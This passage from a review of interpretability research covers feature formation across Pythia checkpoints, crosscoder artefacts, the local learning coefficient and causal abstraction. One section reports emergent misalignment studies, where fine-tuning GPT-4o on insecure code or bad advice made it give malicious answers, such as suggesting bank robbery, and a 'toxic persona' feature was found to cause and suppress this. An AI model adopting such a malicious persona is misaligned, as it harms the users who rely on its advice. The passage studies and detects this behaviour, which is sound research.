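where $\Omega$ penalises activity. A feature keeps its number throughout, while its direction $W_{dec,i}^\theta$ can change. If it is no use at some checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its decoder norm there towards zero, so the norm indicates how strongly the feature is present. A feature with norms of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 at four checkpoints formed mainly between the second and the third. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes to detect when each feature was active, and the probes generally did worse at checkpoints where the norm was small.

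### Features that only look new

A norm of zero doesn't prove that a concept is absent. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. A crosscoder with the standard L1 penalty, where $\Omega$ is the size of the contribution, marked 3,176 features as existing only in the chat model. Most of them were false positives, for two reasons.

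The penalty can make the crosscoder omit a weak feature. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.04 to the original model's, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Recording the weak contribution would reduce the squared error by 0.0016 but add 0.004 to the penalty. Omitting it therefore gives a lower loss, and the concept looks new in the chat model.

The crosscoder can also split a concept that both models share into two features, one for each model. The penalty for one shared feature is $f(\|d^{base}\| + \|d^{chat}\|)$, where $d$ is the feature's direction in each model. The penalty for two separate features is $f\|d^{base}\| + f\|d^{chat}\|$, which is the same, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

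To detect these errors, they took each feature's direction in the chat model and calculated how much of it best fits the original model's activations, relative to the amount that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the feature is new. They also replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch. This rule doesn't push small decoder norms toward zero, and a concept split between two features now uses two of the limited places in the batch instead of one. The features this crosscoder marked as new were much more likely to be new, and included ones for false information, personal questions and several triggers for refusing a request.

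Ge and colleagues use a different penalty, but it behaves like L1 for weak contributions and also adds up separately at each checkpoint, so both errors could make a feature seem to start later than it did. They argue that splitting would waste space in the dictionary, and report seeing it only rarely.

### Word statistics first

In the middle layers that Ge and colleagues studied, the features fell into two main groups. One group existed in the untrained network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. The other began to form mostly around step 1,000 of 143,000. The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, so the model must be learning something else then.

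Ge and colleagues explain this by proposing that the model learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. If "of" were followed by "the" half the time and by "a" and "his" a quarter of the time each, a model using only these frequencies could not get its average loss after "of" below 1.04 nats. Early in training, Pythia's predictions quickly came to match the single-token and two-token frequencies in its training data, and its loss approached the minimum possible from those frequencies alone. Earlier work, including a 2024 study by Belrose and co-authors, had also found that networks learn simple statistics first.

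Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, offer a theory of why. They treat training as the acquisition of separate computations, and derive that the time to acquire computation $q$ is roughly

$$T_q \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q},$$

where $p_q$ is the share of examples that need it and $\kappa_q$ is its difficulty given what the model can already do. A computation needed in 1% of examples takes ten times as long as an equally hard one needed in 10%. Token frequencies help with every prediction and are easy to learn, so they should come first. The derivation assumes that a network acquires each computation all at once, and the supporting experiments use toy tasks. In one with 64 tasks of equal difficulty, the more frequent ones were generally learned earlier (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time).

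### From tokens to concepts

Most features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. This is less surprising for features that were only then forming, because a feature that barely exists has no meaningful direction, and random directions in a large space are nearly always close to perpendicular. After this shift, features rotated slowly, and most that had formed lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints.

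Simpler features tended to appear earlier. Features that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads form at around step 1,000 in Pythia, so the features that depend on repeated text seem to keep developing long after that. The overall trend was modest, with a correlation of only 0.31 between the complexity of 100 features, as rated by a language model, and the step at which each feature peaked.

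Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, used a different method and found that features form in a similar order. They trained an autoencoder for each checkpoint of Pythia-410M, starting each from the previous checkpoint's trained autoencoder so that features kept their numbers. Features for single tokens were present from the start. Features for concepts, such as one active on both "authentication" and "getRole()", formed later, some from features that at first had no clear pattern of activation. The early single-token features look like those Heap and colleagues found in random networks, so their presence is weak evidence of what training has taught the model.

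To measure how fast a feature forms, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens in context that activate it most at the end of training. At each earlier checkpoint, they computed

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{those 25}) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{random tokens}),$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{sim}}$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations. If the 25 have an average similarity of 0.7 and random tokens 0.2, the score is 0.5. For most concept features it rose gradually. Ge and colleagues, by contrast, found both gradual and abrupt cases. Because Xu and colleagues chose the 25 examples at the end, their score can't register features that formed and then disappeared. They also report that feature directions kept drifting after the features had become recognisable, and settled only late in training.

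These studies show when a feature exists, but not whether the model uses it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) therefore estimates how much removing each feature would harm subject–verb agreement at three checkpoints, and expresses each effect as a share of the feature's total across the three. In Pythia-1B, a feature for plural nouns that denote people, such as "students", had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The shares for a feature that represents the word fragment "-ans" fell from 0.53 to 0.33 to 0.15. In general, the features that mattered most shifted from word fragments to grammatical categories during training. However, the paper's crosscoder uses the L1 penalty, which can wrongly shrink a feature's norm to zero at a checkpoint. The feature will then also seem to have no effect there.

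Ge and colleagues also traced subject-verb agreement, in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the phrase "near the desk" and where it ends. Several features were each the most important at different points in training, much as the main agreement heads in Pythia-1B replaced one another.

### When the output lags behind

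The step at which a behaviour appears may also be misleading. A logit depends on the final hidden state $h$ and on the token's row $w$ in the unembedding matrix, and training changes both:

$$\Delta \ell = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w.$$

Suppose $h$ and $w$ are single numbers and the logit is their product. If $h$ goes from 2 to 3 and $w$ from 1 to 4, the logit rises by 10, from 2 to 12. Changing $h$ alone would raise it by 1.

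In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) decoded the hidden states of one checkpoint with the unembedding matrix of another. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 ranks "is" above "are". Decoding the same hidden state with the final checkpoint's unembedding matrix gives "are", so the hidden state already contained the information needed for the correct verb, but the unembedding matrix at step 1,000 couldn't yet decode it.

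They also fitted a crosscoder to the rows of the matrix and found that the matrix reorganises between about steps 500 and 1,600. Many of the changes in Pythia described so far take place in the same period.

| Pythia training step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 128 | Features from the untrained network weaken, then recover |
| About 500–1,600 | The unembedding matrix reorganises |
| About 1,000 | Most new features start to form, and directions turn |
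| 1,000–5,000 | Previous-token features appear |
| 10,000–100,000 | Most induction features appear |

He and colleagues then trained three small models that differed only in how fast the unembedding matrix learned. With faster learning, the output caught up with the hidden state sooner, and the final loss hardly changed. The experiment had only one run per setting and used models of just 31 million parameters, but it directly changed the suspected cause. Any claim that an internal structure appears before the behaviour it supports now needs this check, because a slow-learning unembedding matrix could cause the delay.

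### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning offers a simpler comparison, between one model before and after. The two can differ in surprising ways. In early 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first when asked for ten quick ways to make money. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning that only rewarded wrong answers also produced misalignment. Wang and colleagues suspected that training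 was drawing on something already in the model, because a reward conveys much less information than a written answer.

To look for it, they trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its pretraining data. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 44 questions that tend to bring out misalignment, and calculate how much each feature's average activation rose.
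2. Take the 1,000 features that rose most, averaged over nine misaligned models.
3. Steer the original model with each one, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token. Keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Subtract the same directions in the misaligned models, and see whether they behave better.
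5. Read the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

Several of the ten features corresponded to morally dubious characters. Adding the strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad answers sometimes produced written reasoning that named such a character, for example a "bad boy" persona.

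The toxic persona feature was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined, and its activation rose more in those models than in the well-behaved ones. This difference is partly due to how they chose the feature, since they selected features whose activation rose in misaligned models. A more impressive result is that the feature sometimes signaled misalignment before their ordinary tests of the model's answers did.

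### What the persona features explain

The comparison helps explain why the misbehaviour is so broad. If training on bad car advice strengthens a general representation of a malicious character, the model will behave like that character on other subjects too. This explanation also fits how easily the effect can be reversed, since fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

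The steering results are good causal evidence, but a large change to the activations can produce a behaviour through a mechanism the fine-tuned model doesn't use. A closer test would hold the feature at its value in the original model and measure how much misalignment remains. Given the seed results, another autoencoder might also split the toxic persona into several features or merge it with others, so it is safer to use "persona" for a region of activation space than for one exact direction.

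Because the comparison covers a single layer, it doesn't show how the changed weights come to activate the feature or how later layers turn that activation into a harmful answer. The autoencoder also learned its features from pretraining text, so it could easily miss a representation that fine-tuning created from scratch.

Two papers from 2026 strengthen parts of the argument. A feature might become more active just because the model has seen more text about a subject such as cars. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless examples from the same field, so that changes due to the subject cancel out. A feature found in a misaligned model might also only describe the result of fine-tuning. To address this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a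 small set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, and compares causal tests on them with tests on random sets of the same size. This is better evidence that fine-tuning uses something the model already had.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explores the possibility that harmful fine-tuning instead damages the model's ability to keep different personas distinct. It proposes an experiment to separate this collapse from a simple shift towards a bad persona. The experiment would fine-tune the model on the harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires as each persona did before. If the assistant still turns malicious while the other personas stay distinct, the collapse isn't needed to explain the misalignment.

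## Measuring when attention heads specialise

The research on induction heads, name movers and persona features began with a behaviour or a known kind of part. Another approach begins with the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Researchers measure how freely a head's weights can vary without raising the loss, and track this through training. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Much of this work on language models comes from the research organisation Timaeus and its collaborators, who call their programme developmental interpretability. Barez and colleagues list it among six main orientations in the field.

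### How fast the volume shrinks

The central quantity is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted from Watanabe's theory. Take a network at a minimum of the loss, with weights $w^*$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

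The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. When $m$ is 1, the logarithm drops out, and halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$. Specifying weights whose loss is twice as close to the minimum then takes $\lambda$ more bits, so a lower coefficient means a simpler solution.

Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The settings within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.04 to 0.01 cuts the area to a quarter. Now suppose the loss is $w_1^2$, so the second weight doesn't affect it. These settings then form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and the same reduction in $\epsilon$ only halves its area.

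| Loss | Coefficient | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | Each weight contributes 1/2 |
| $100w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | Steepness makes no difference |
| $w_1^2$ | 1/2 | One weight is unused |
| $(w_1 + w_2)^2$ | 1/2 | Opposite changes cancel out |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^4$ | 3/4 | The second weight matters, but only weakly near zero |

The fourth row is closer to a real network than the third, because both weights affect the loss, but only through their sum. The second row shows that a much steeper loss can have the same coefficient, which is a reason not to treat the coefficient as a measure of how flat the loss is.

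### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead sample settings around $w^*$ and average their loss. Each sampling step moves the weights slightly down the gradient, pulls them back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise. The samples approximately follow the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\right\},$$

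and the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left[\,\overline{L_n(w)} - L_n(w^*)\right],$$

where the bar marks the average over samples. $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler prefers low loss, and $\gamma$ controls the pull towards $w^*$.

The formula gives the right answer for the strip. If we ignore the pull, a loss of $w_1^2$ gives $w_1$ a variance of $1/(2n\beta)$, so the average rise in loss is also $1/(2n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. The unused weight adds nothing, but it would drift indefinitely without the pull.

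### Five stages of training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with two layers of attention heads, no MLP blocks and about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

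| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and later tokens became easier to predict |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

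The order agrees with what other researchers saw in Pythia, where simple word statistics also came first. The researchers found the first four stages in each of five seeds, but when the same group trained further copies of the model for a later study, some had no third stage.

The idea behind these divisions comes from Bayesian statistics. As the number of examples $n$ grows, a Bayesian learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of roughly $nL + \lambda \log n$. If one region has a loss $L$ of 0.30 and a coefficient $\lambda$ of 2, and another has a loss of 0.28 and a coefficient of 5, the learner favours the simpler first region at 500 examples and the more accurate second region from about 1,040. A sudden change in the coefficient could therefore mark a switch from one solution to another.

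This is only an analogy for ordinary training, which follows gradients and doesn't sample from a Bayesian distribution. It also fits the third stage poorly, because the coefficient fell then, whereas the standard examples of such switches involve a rise. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theory of these falls an open problem.

### One head and one kind of text

A single number for the whole model can't show which part has changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore refined the measure in two ways. They let only one head's weights vary while holding the rest fixed, and they measured the loss on a chosen kind of text. With $V$ for the head's weights and $q'$ for the text, the refined coefficient is

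$$\lambda(w^*; V, q') = -\lim_{t\to 0}\log_2 \frac{\mathrm{vol}(t/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(t)},$$

where $\mathrm{vol}(t)$ is the volume of settings of that head alone whose loss on that text is within $t$ of its value at $w^*$.

They applied it to the 16 heads of the same small model. They had separately used attention patterns and ablation to identify two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, and two induction heads. The other 11 mostly helped predict multigrams, which are common token sequences that may have gaps, such as "prevent … from".

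Heads of the same type followed similar curves during training. In the second layer, clustering algorithms that used only the curves separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. When set to find more clusters, they also paired the two heads that match brackets and similar constructions. Multigram heads that had memorised more sequences tended to end with higher coefficients, as one would expect if the coefficient measures how much information a head holds.

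The clusters were less clear in the first layer, where one multigram head initially clustered with the previous-token and current-token heads. Each layer had only eight curves, and although the algorithm used no labels, Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye, knowing what they hoped to see. Three further seeds provide better evidence, because clusters fitted to the first run mostly sorted their heads correctly.

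Measuring the coefficients on computer code showed differences that did not appear on ordinary text. The induction heads had higher coefficients than the multigram heads in their layer, which makes sense because code repeats names and syntax. The two induction heads also differed from each other, although they had ended with nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text. Head 1:6 (layer 1, head 6, counting from zero) had the higher coefficient on code, so Wang and colleagues predicted that it had specialised in patterns typical of code. Ablating it most impaired the model's predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The coefficient curves on code also suggested that the other induction head had formed several thousand steps earlier, and ablation at successive checkpoints supported this.

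### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues next used a one-layer transformer's predictions as the reference data. A head's coefficient on these data indicates how much it contributes to predictions that need only one layer. From the third stage onwards, this coefficient fell relative to the coefficient on ordinary text, with some of the largest drops in the first layer's multigram heads. The drops in these heads were unexpected because ablation showed that they predicted multigrams throughout training.

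The researchers suspected that the first-layer heads were predicting fewer simple sequences because they were now supporting the second layer. They tested this with path patching, replacing the first-layer multigram heads' outputs with averages only along the path into head 1:5, which closes brackets. Late in training, this raised the loss on nested brackets, but by the end it had little effect on brackets that weren't nested. Other sequences also moved between layers. At step 8,500 a first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", but by the end of training a second-layer head did this instead.

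They call this cooperation the multigram circuit. It is the best example of the method leading to something new, although most of the evidence for it came from patching. The causal evidence covers only one head and nested brackets, which is narrower than the name suggests. For the other heads, the main evidence is that second-layer heads increasingly read from the directions that first-layer heads write to, which doesn't show what information passes between them.

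### Susceptibilities

Choosing a kind of text still requires a guess about what a head might specialise in. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, developed a measure that can work through many tokens at once. A susceptibility is the rate at which a component's expected loss under small weight changes responds when the data shift slightly, for instance towards legal text. One can calculate it without retraining the model. For a component $C$ and a token $y$ in context $x$, it is

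$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big],$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in overall loss when only $C$'s weights move, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, and $L$ is the overall loss.

Suppose three samples of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the token's loss by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 more than the overall loss. The covariance is about 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013. Damaging the head raises the loss on this token more than the overall loss, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A susceptibility that is positive after subtracting the average over tokens suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

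Baker and colleagues calculated these values for every head in the two-layer model on many thousands of tokens, then looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern was nearly the same in all heads and seemed to reflect where words begin and end. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in four seeds.

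Recovering a known circuit without searching for it is impressive, but this second pattern accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, so a researcher who didn't already know about induction heads might easily have ignored it. The third pattern was related to brackets, but it matched the known bracket heads less clearly.

### A test in Pythia-1B

Researchers have since applied these measures to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), those studies had no independently identified mechanism to check their results against. To provide one, Ji and colleagues used interventions to find 26 heads and MLP blocks that help Pythia-1B close brackets. They then measured the geometry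 of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints.

At the end of training, the estimated coefficient ranked components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

The comparison over training is more relevant to developmental interpretability. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect. The correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when the component's own ablation effect was replaced with the typical effect across the whole model. Much of the agreement therefore reflects changes that happened in most components at the same time.

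They also calculated a version that counts constrained directions, which is closer to the local learning coefficient. This version was more specific to individual components, but it largely missed the growth of the circuit. Its changes correlated at 0.47 with changes in ablation effect for components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit components grew more important along directions that were already constrained. The same happens in the two-weight example, where changing $w_1^2$ to $100w_1^2$ makes the first weight matter far more but leaves the coefficient at 1.

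This is a serious problem for dating the growth of a mechanism from the coefficient alone. Still, the evidence comes from one model and one artificial task, and Pythia-1B closed only about 60% of the brackets correctly.

### Cost and sampler settings

Estimating the coefficient at every checkpoint took about 200 GPU-hours for Hoogland and colleagues' 3-million-parameter model. They later used fewer samples and needed about two TPU-hours per run. Refined coefficients and susceptibilities require separate sampling for each component. Proponents say that the computation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas the computation needed for the full matrix of second derivatives grows with the square of that number.

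The sampler's settings are harder to choose. If the steps are too large, the estimate can explode, and if the pull towards the starting point is too weak, the sampler can move to a region with lower loss. Settings that work at the end of training may fail earlier. Wang and colleagues found that the third stage ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000 on some kinds of text, earlier than in the original study. They think the likely cause was a change in $n\beta$ from 23 to 30.

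Ji and colleagues report a worse problem in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the pull towards the trained weights strong enough to prevent this, the result depended on the pull and no longer on the loss. They solved this by accepting only samples that preserved the predictions.

Within that region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic, so sampling added very little to ordinary measures of curvature. In the two-layer model, however, the boundary between the second and third stages was visible in the coefficient but not in total curvature. This may be partly because the samples used to estimate the coefficient were further from the trained weights.

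There is also a theoretical gap, because the definition applies only at a minimum of the loss and a model in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still report stable estimates when the pull is strong enough, but can't yet explain why. Wang and colleagues expect the estimates to rank heads correctly, but don't vouch for the exact values. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure of volume based on changes in the model's predictions. This measure needs no artificial pull, works away from minima and requires far fewer samples.

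### Detecting and forecasting

Most of the transitions found this way, including the formation of induction heads, were already known. Hoogland and colleagues reply that the coefficient can signal a change that nobody has yet explained, while the progress measures for modular addition require knowing the mechanism in advance. The multigram circuit supports this. But even in that case the researchers analysed a completed run, and a signal that appears as a head changes gives no advance warning.

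*Patterning* (2026) gives a stronger response by using susceptibilities to alter training. It reports that reweighting the training data according to the second pattern, which is associated with induction, made the induction circuit form earlier or later. In a separate parenthesis-balancing task, the same approach selected which of two algorithms a network learned. These results show that susceptibilities can predict how a change in the data will affect a circuit. Both experiments used small models and concerned mechanisms the researchers already understood, so the approach has not been tested at forecasting an unknown mechanism.

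## What the cases count as an explanation, and what training evidence adds

Researchers who measure the geometry of a head's weights and researchers who trace names through GPT-2 both say they are explaining the network, but they count different results as success. The table compares nine of their claims. "Found" marks a refuting result that someone has already reported for at least part of the claim.

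| Claim | Unit of explanation | Main test passed | What would refute it | What the study of training changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT learns grammar by attending to grammatical neighbours | Attention heads | Suppressing this attention in training lowered grammatical accuracy | Suppressing attention to equally close, unrelated words does the same damage | It supplied nearly all the causal evidence |
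| Induction heads drive in-context learning | Pairs of attention heads | Ablation, and an architecture that brought the ability forward | The ability survives without them (found for few-shot tasks in larger models) | It showed function-vector heads forming later, often from induction heads |
| GPT-2 picks a name by ruling out the repeated one | 26 heads in seven groups | Path patching, and a correct prediction about repeated names | Circuit and model choose differently (found for some sentences) | In Pythia, roles outlasted the heads that filled them |
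| Pythia copies rare and common words the same way | Connections between components | Circuits for some words worked on others | The shared connections work for only one kind of word | Little so far |
| Middle MLP layers store facts | Layers and weight matrices | Restoring activations, editing weights | Edits work as well where tracing finds little (found) | It separated storing a fact from learning to retrieve it |
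| A small network adds numbers as angles | Waves in weights and activations | Removing five frequencies ruined performance | Performance survives without them | The procedure formed long before test accuracy rose |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies the state before its capital | Learned features | Swapping Texas for California gave "Sacramento" | The swap leaves the answer unchanged | Nothing so far |
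| A persona feature produces emergent misalignment | A direction in the activations | Adding it caused misalignment, subtracting it suppressed it | Misalignment persists with the feature held at its original value | Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning identified the feature |
| The local learning coefficient tracks specialising heads | One head's weights | Its curves sorted heads by type | It misses the growth of a known circuit (found in Pythia-1B) | The measure relies on training curves |

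The refuting results mostly narrowed claims rather than overturning them. For example, induction heads still account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models when researchers measure it by token loss. The tests in the third column differ so much because the researchers disagree about what an explanation should do.

### Finding the parts that make a difference

Most of the cases rely on the idea that one can establish that a part is responsible for a behaviour by intervening on it. The idea comes from the philosophy of science, and Millière and Buckner (2024) apply it to language models in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

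Decoding information from a network doesn't meet this standard. Millière and Buckner compare it to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples, which wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. A full mathematical description of the network, though accurate, doesn't meet the standard either, because it doesn't pick out what is responsible for a particular behaviour.

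GPT-2's name movers count as direct causes, even though the model can still do the task without them when the backup heads compensate. This is because a direct cause is judged with everything else held fixed, including the backup heads.

Making a difference is a fairly easy standard for a part to meet. A part can do so just by supplying a constant signal that later layers depend on, as some neurons did for questions about capital cities. We can also know that a part matters without knowing what procedure it belongs to.

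### Matching an algorithm to the network

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set it out with two causal models, each consisting of variables and rules for computing them. The low-level model $L$ is the network, and its variables are activations. The high-level model $H$ is the proposed algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. $H$ abstracts $L$ if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

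$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

An algorithm with three variables, City, State and Capital, might work out State from City and Capital from State. If $\tau$ maps one block of activations in a middle layer to State, an experimenter can test the match by copying that block from a prompt about Oakland into a run about Dallas. With State set to California, the algorithm gives Sacramento, so the network should too. Under a rival algorithm that works out Capital directly from City, the answer would still be Austin. The two algorithms give the same answer on every ordinary prompt, so the swap is needed to distinguish them. Researchers score a proposed match by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps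 on which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement doesn't show where the network represents State. Constructive abstraction, a stricter version, therefore assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own non-overlapping block of network variables.

Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate neurons, so researchers usually re-express the activations in new coordinates first. Suppose a network stores State in the sum of two neurons and something else in their difference, and the neurons have activations (3, 1) for Dallas and (2, 4) for Oakland. Giving the Dallas run Oakland's sum of 6 while keeping its own difference of 2 produces (4, 2). Copying one or both of Oakland's activations would not produce this. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judged whether two pairs of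 objects were both matched or both mismatched. Researchers could not find the intermediate judgements about each pair in any group of neurons, but they found them after rotating the coordinates of a layer.

### When the mapping does the work

The definition puts no limit on how complicated the new coordinates can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm that solves a task abstracts any network that meets these conditions:

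- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- Different inputs always give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

An activation identifies its input, so the mapping can assign it whatever values the algorithm would compute for that input. When a swap creates a new combination of values, the mapping can translate that combination into any activation that leads to the required answer. For the Dallas prompt, the mapping itself could supply the link between California and Sacramento, even if the network had no representation of states.

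Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings on real networks, including Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm for picking the right name had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. When the mapping was an invertible neural network, the algorithm perfectly fitted even Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. Their accuracy rose roughly along with the model's own, which began to improve at about training step 3,000.

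Flexible mappings also removed evidence about location. In a small network trained on the matching-pairs task, linear mappings fitted much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but non-linear mappings fitted almost perfectly in every layer.

The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. One algorithm for the pairs task stayed at about 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to mappings that were too small. In another test, the fit worsened sharply when the evaluation sentences contained none of the names used to train the mapping.

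Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They point out that philosophers have faced the same problem since Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, under naive definitions, almost anything could count as running almost any program. They reply that a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much. A good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs and after further learning, so the mapping has to suit how the system works. For example, if a child solves the pairs task for shapes and faces by comparing within each pair first, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows.

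They don't require linear mappings, because researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. Others do restrict the mappings. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, allows only linear maps of bounded size when it compares networks.

I think the reply is right, but it helps only if researchers choose the permitted mappings before they see how well each one fits. They should also fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network and test it on new names or objects. The untrained copy serves the same purpose as control tasks for probes. Linear mappings need these checks too, because in Sutter and colleagues' experiments they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the task right.

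### Descriptions that people can read

Research on sparse autoencoders and neurons often uses another standard, that a person who reads a description of a feature should be able to predict when the feature will be active. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. If people are right 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% with it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points.

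The features found in random transformers showed that readable descriptions can be misleading. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar problem in BERT, where neurons seemed to stand for simple concepts partly because researchers had looked at a narrow set of texts. Researchers therefore need to test a description on text from a different source, and to intervene on the feature to show that the model uses it.

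### Explaining how a structure arose

Biderman and colleagues want to know why a model developed a behaviour, not only how the finished model produces it. They suggest judging progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before training ends, change the course of training when it goes wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. They take Darwin as their example. He saw an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that there must be a moth with a proboscis long enough to reach the nectar, which biologists found four decades later.

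Prediction alone isn't enough for an explanation, as they acknowledge, because one can fit a curve to past training runs without knowing what produces its shape. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads form is largely a fit of this kind. The derivation for the toy induction head is better because it explains why the head forms slowly.

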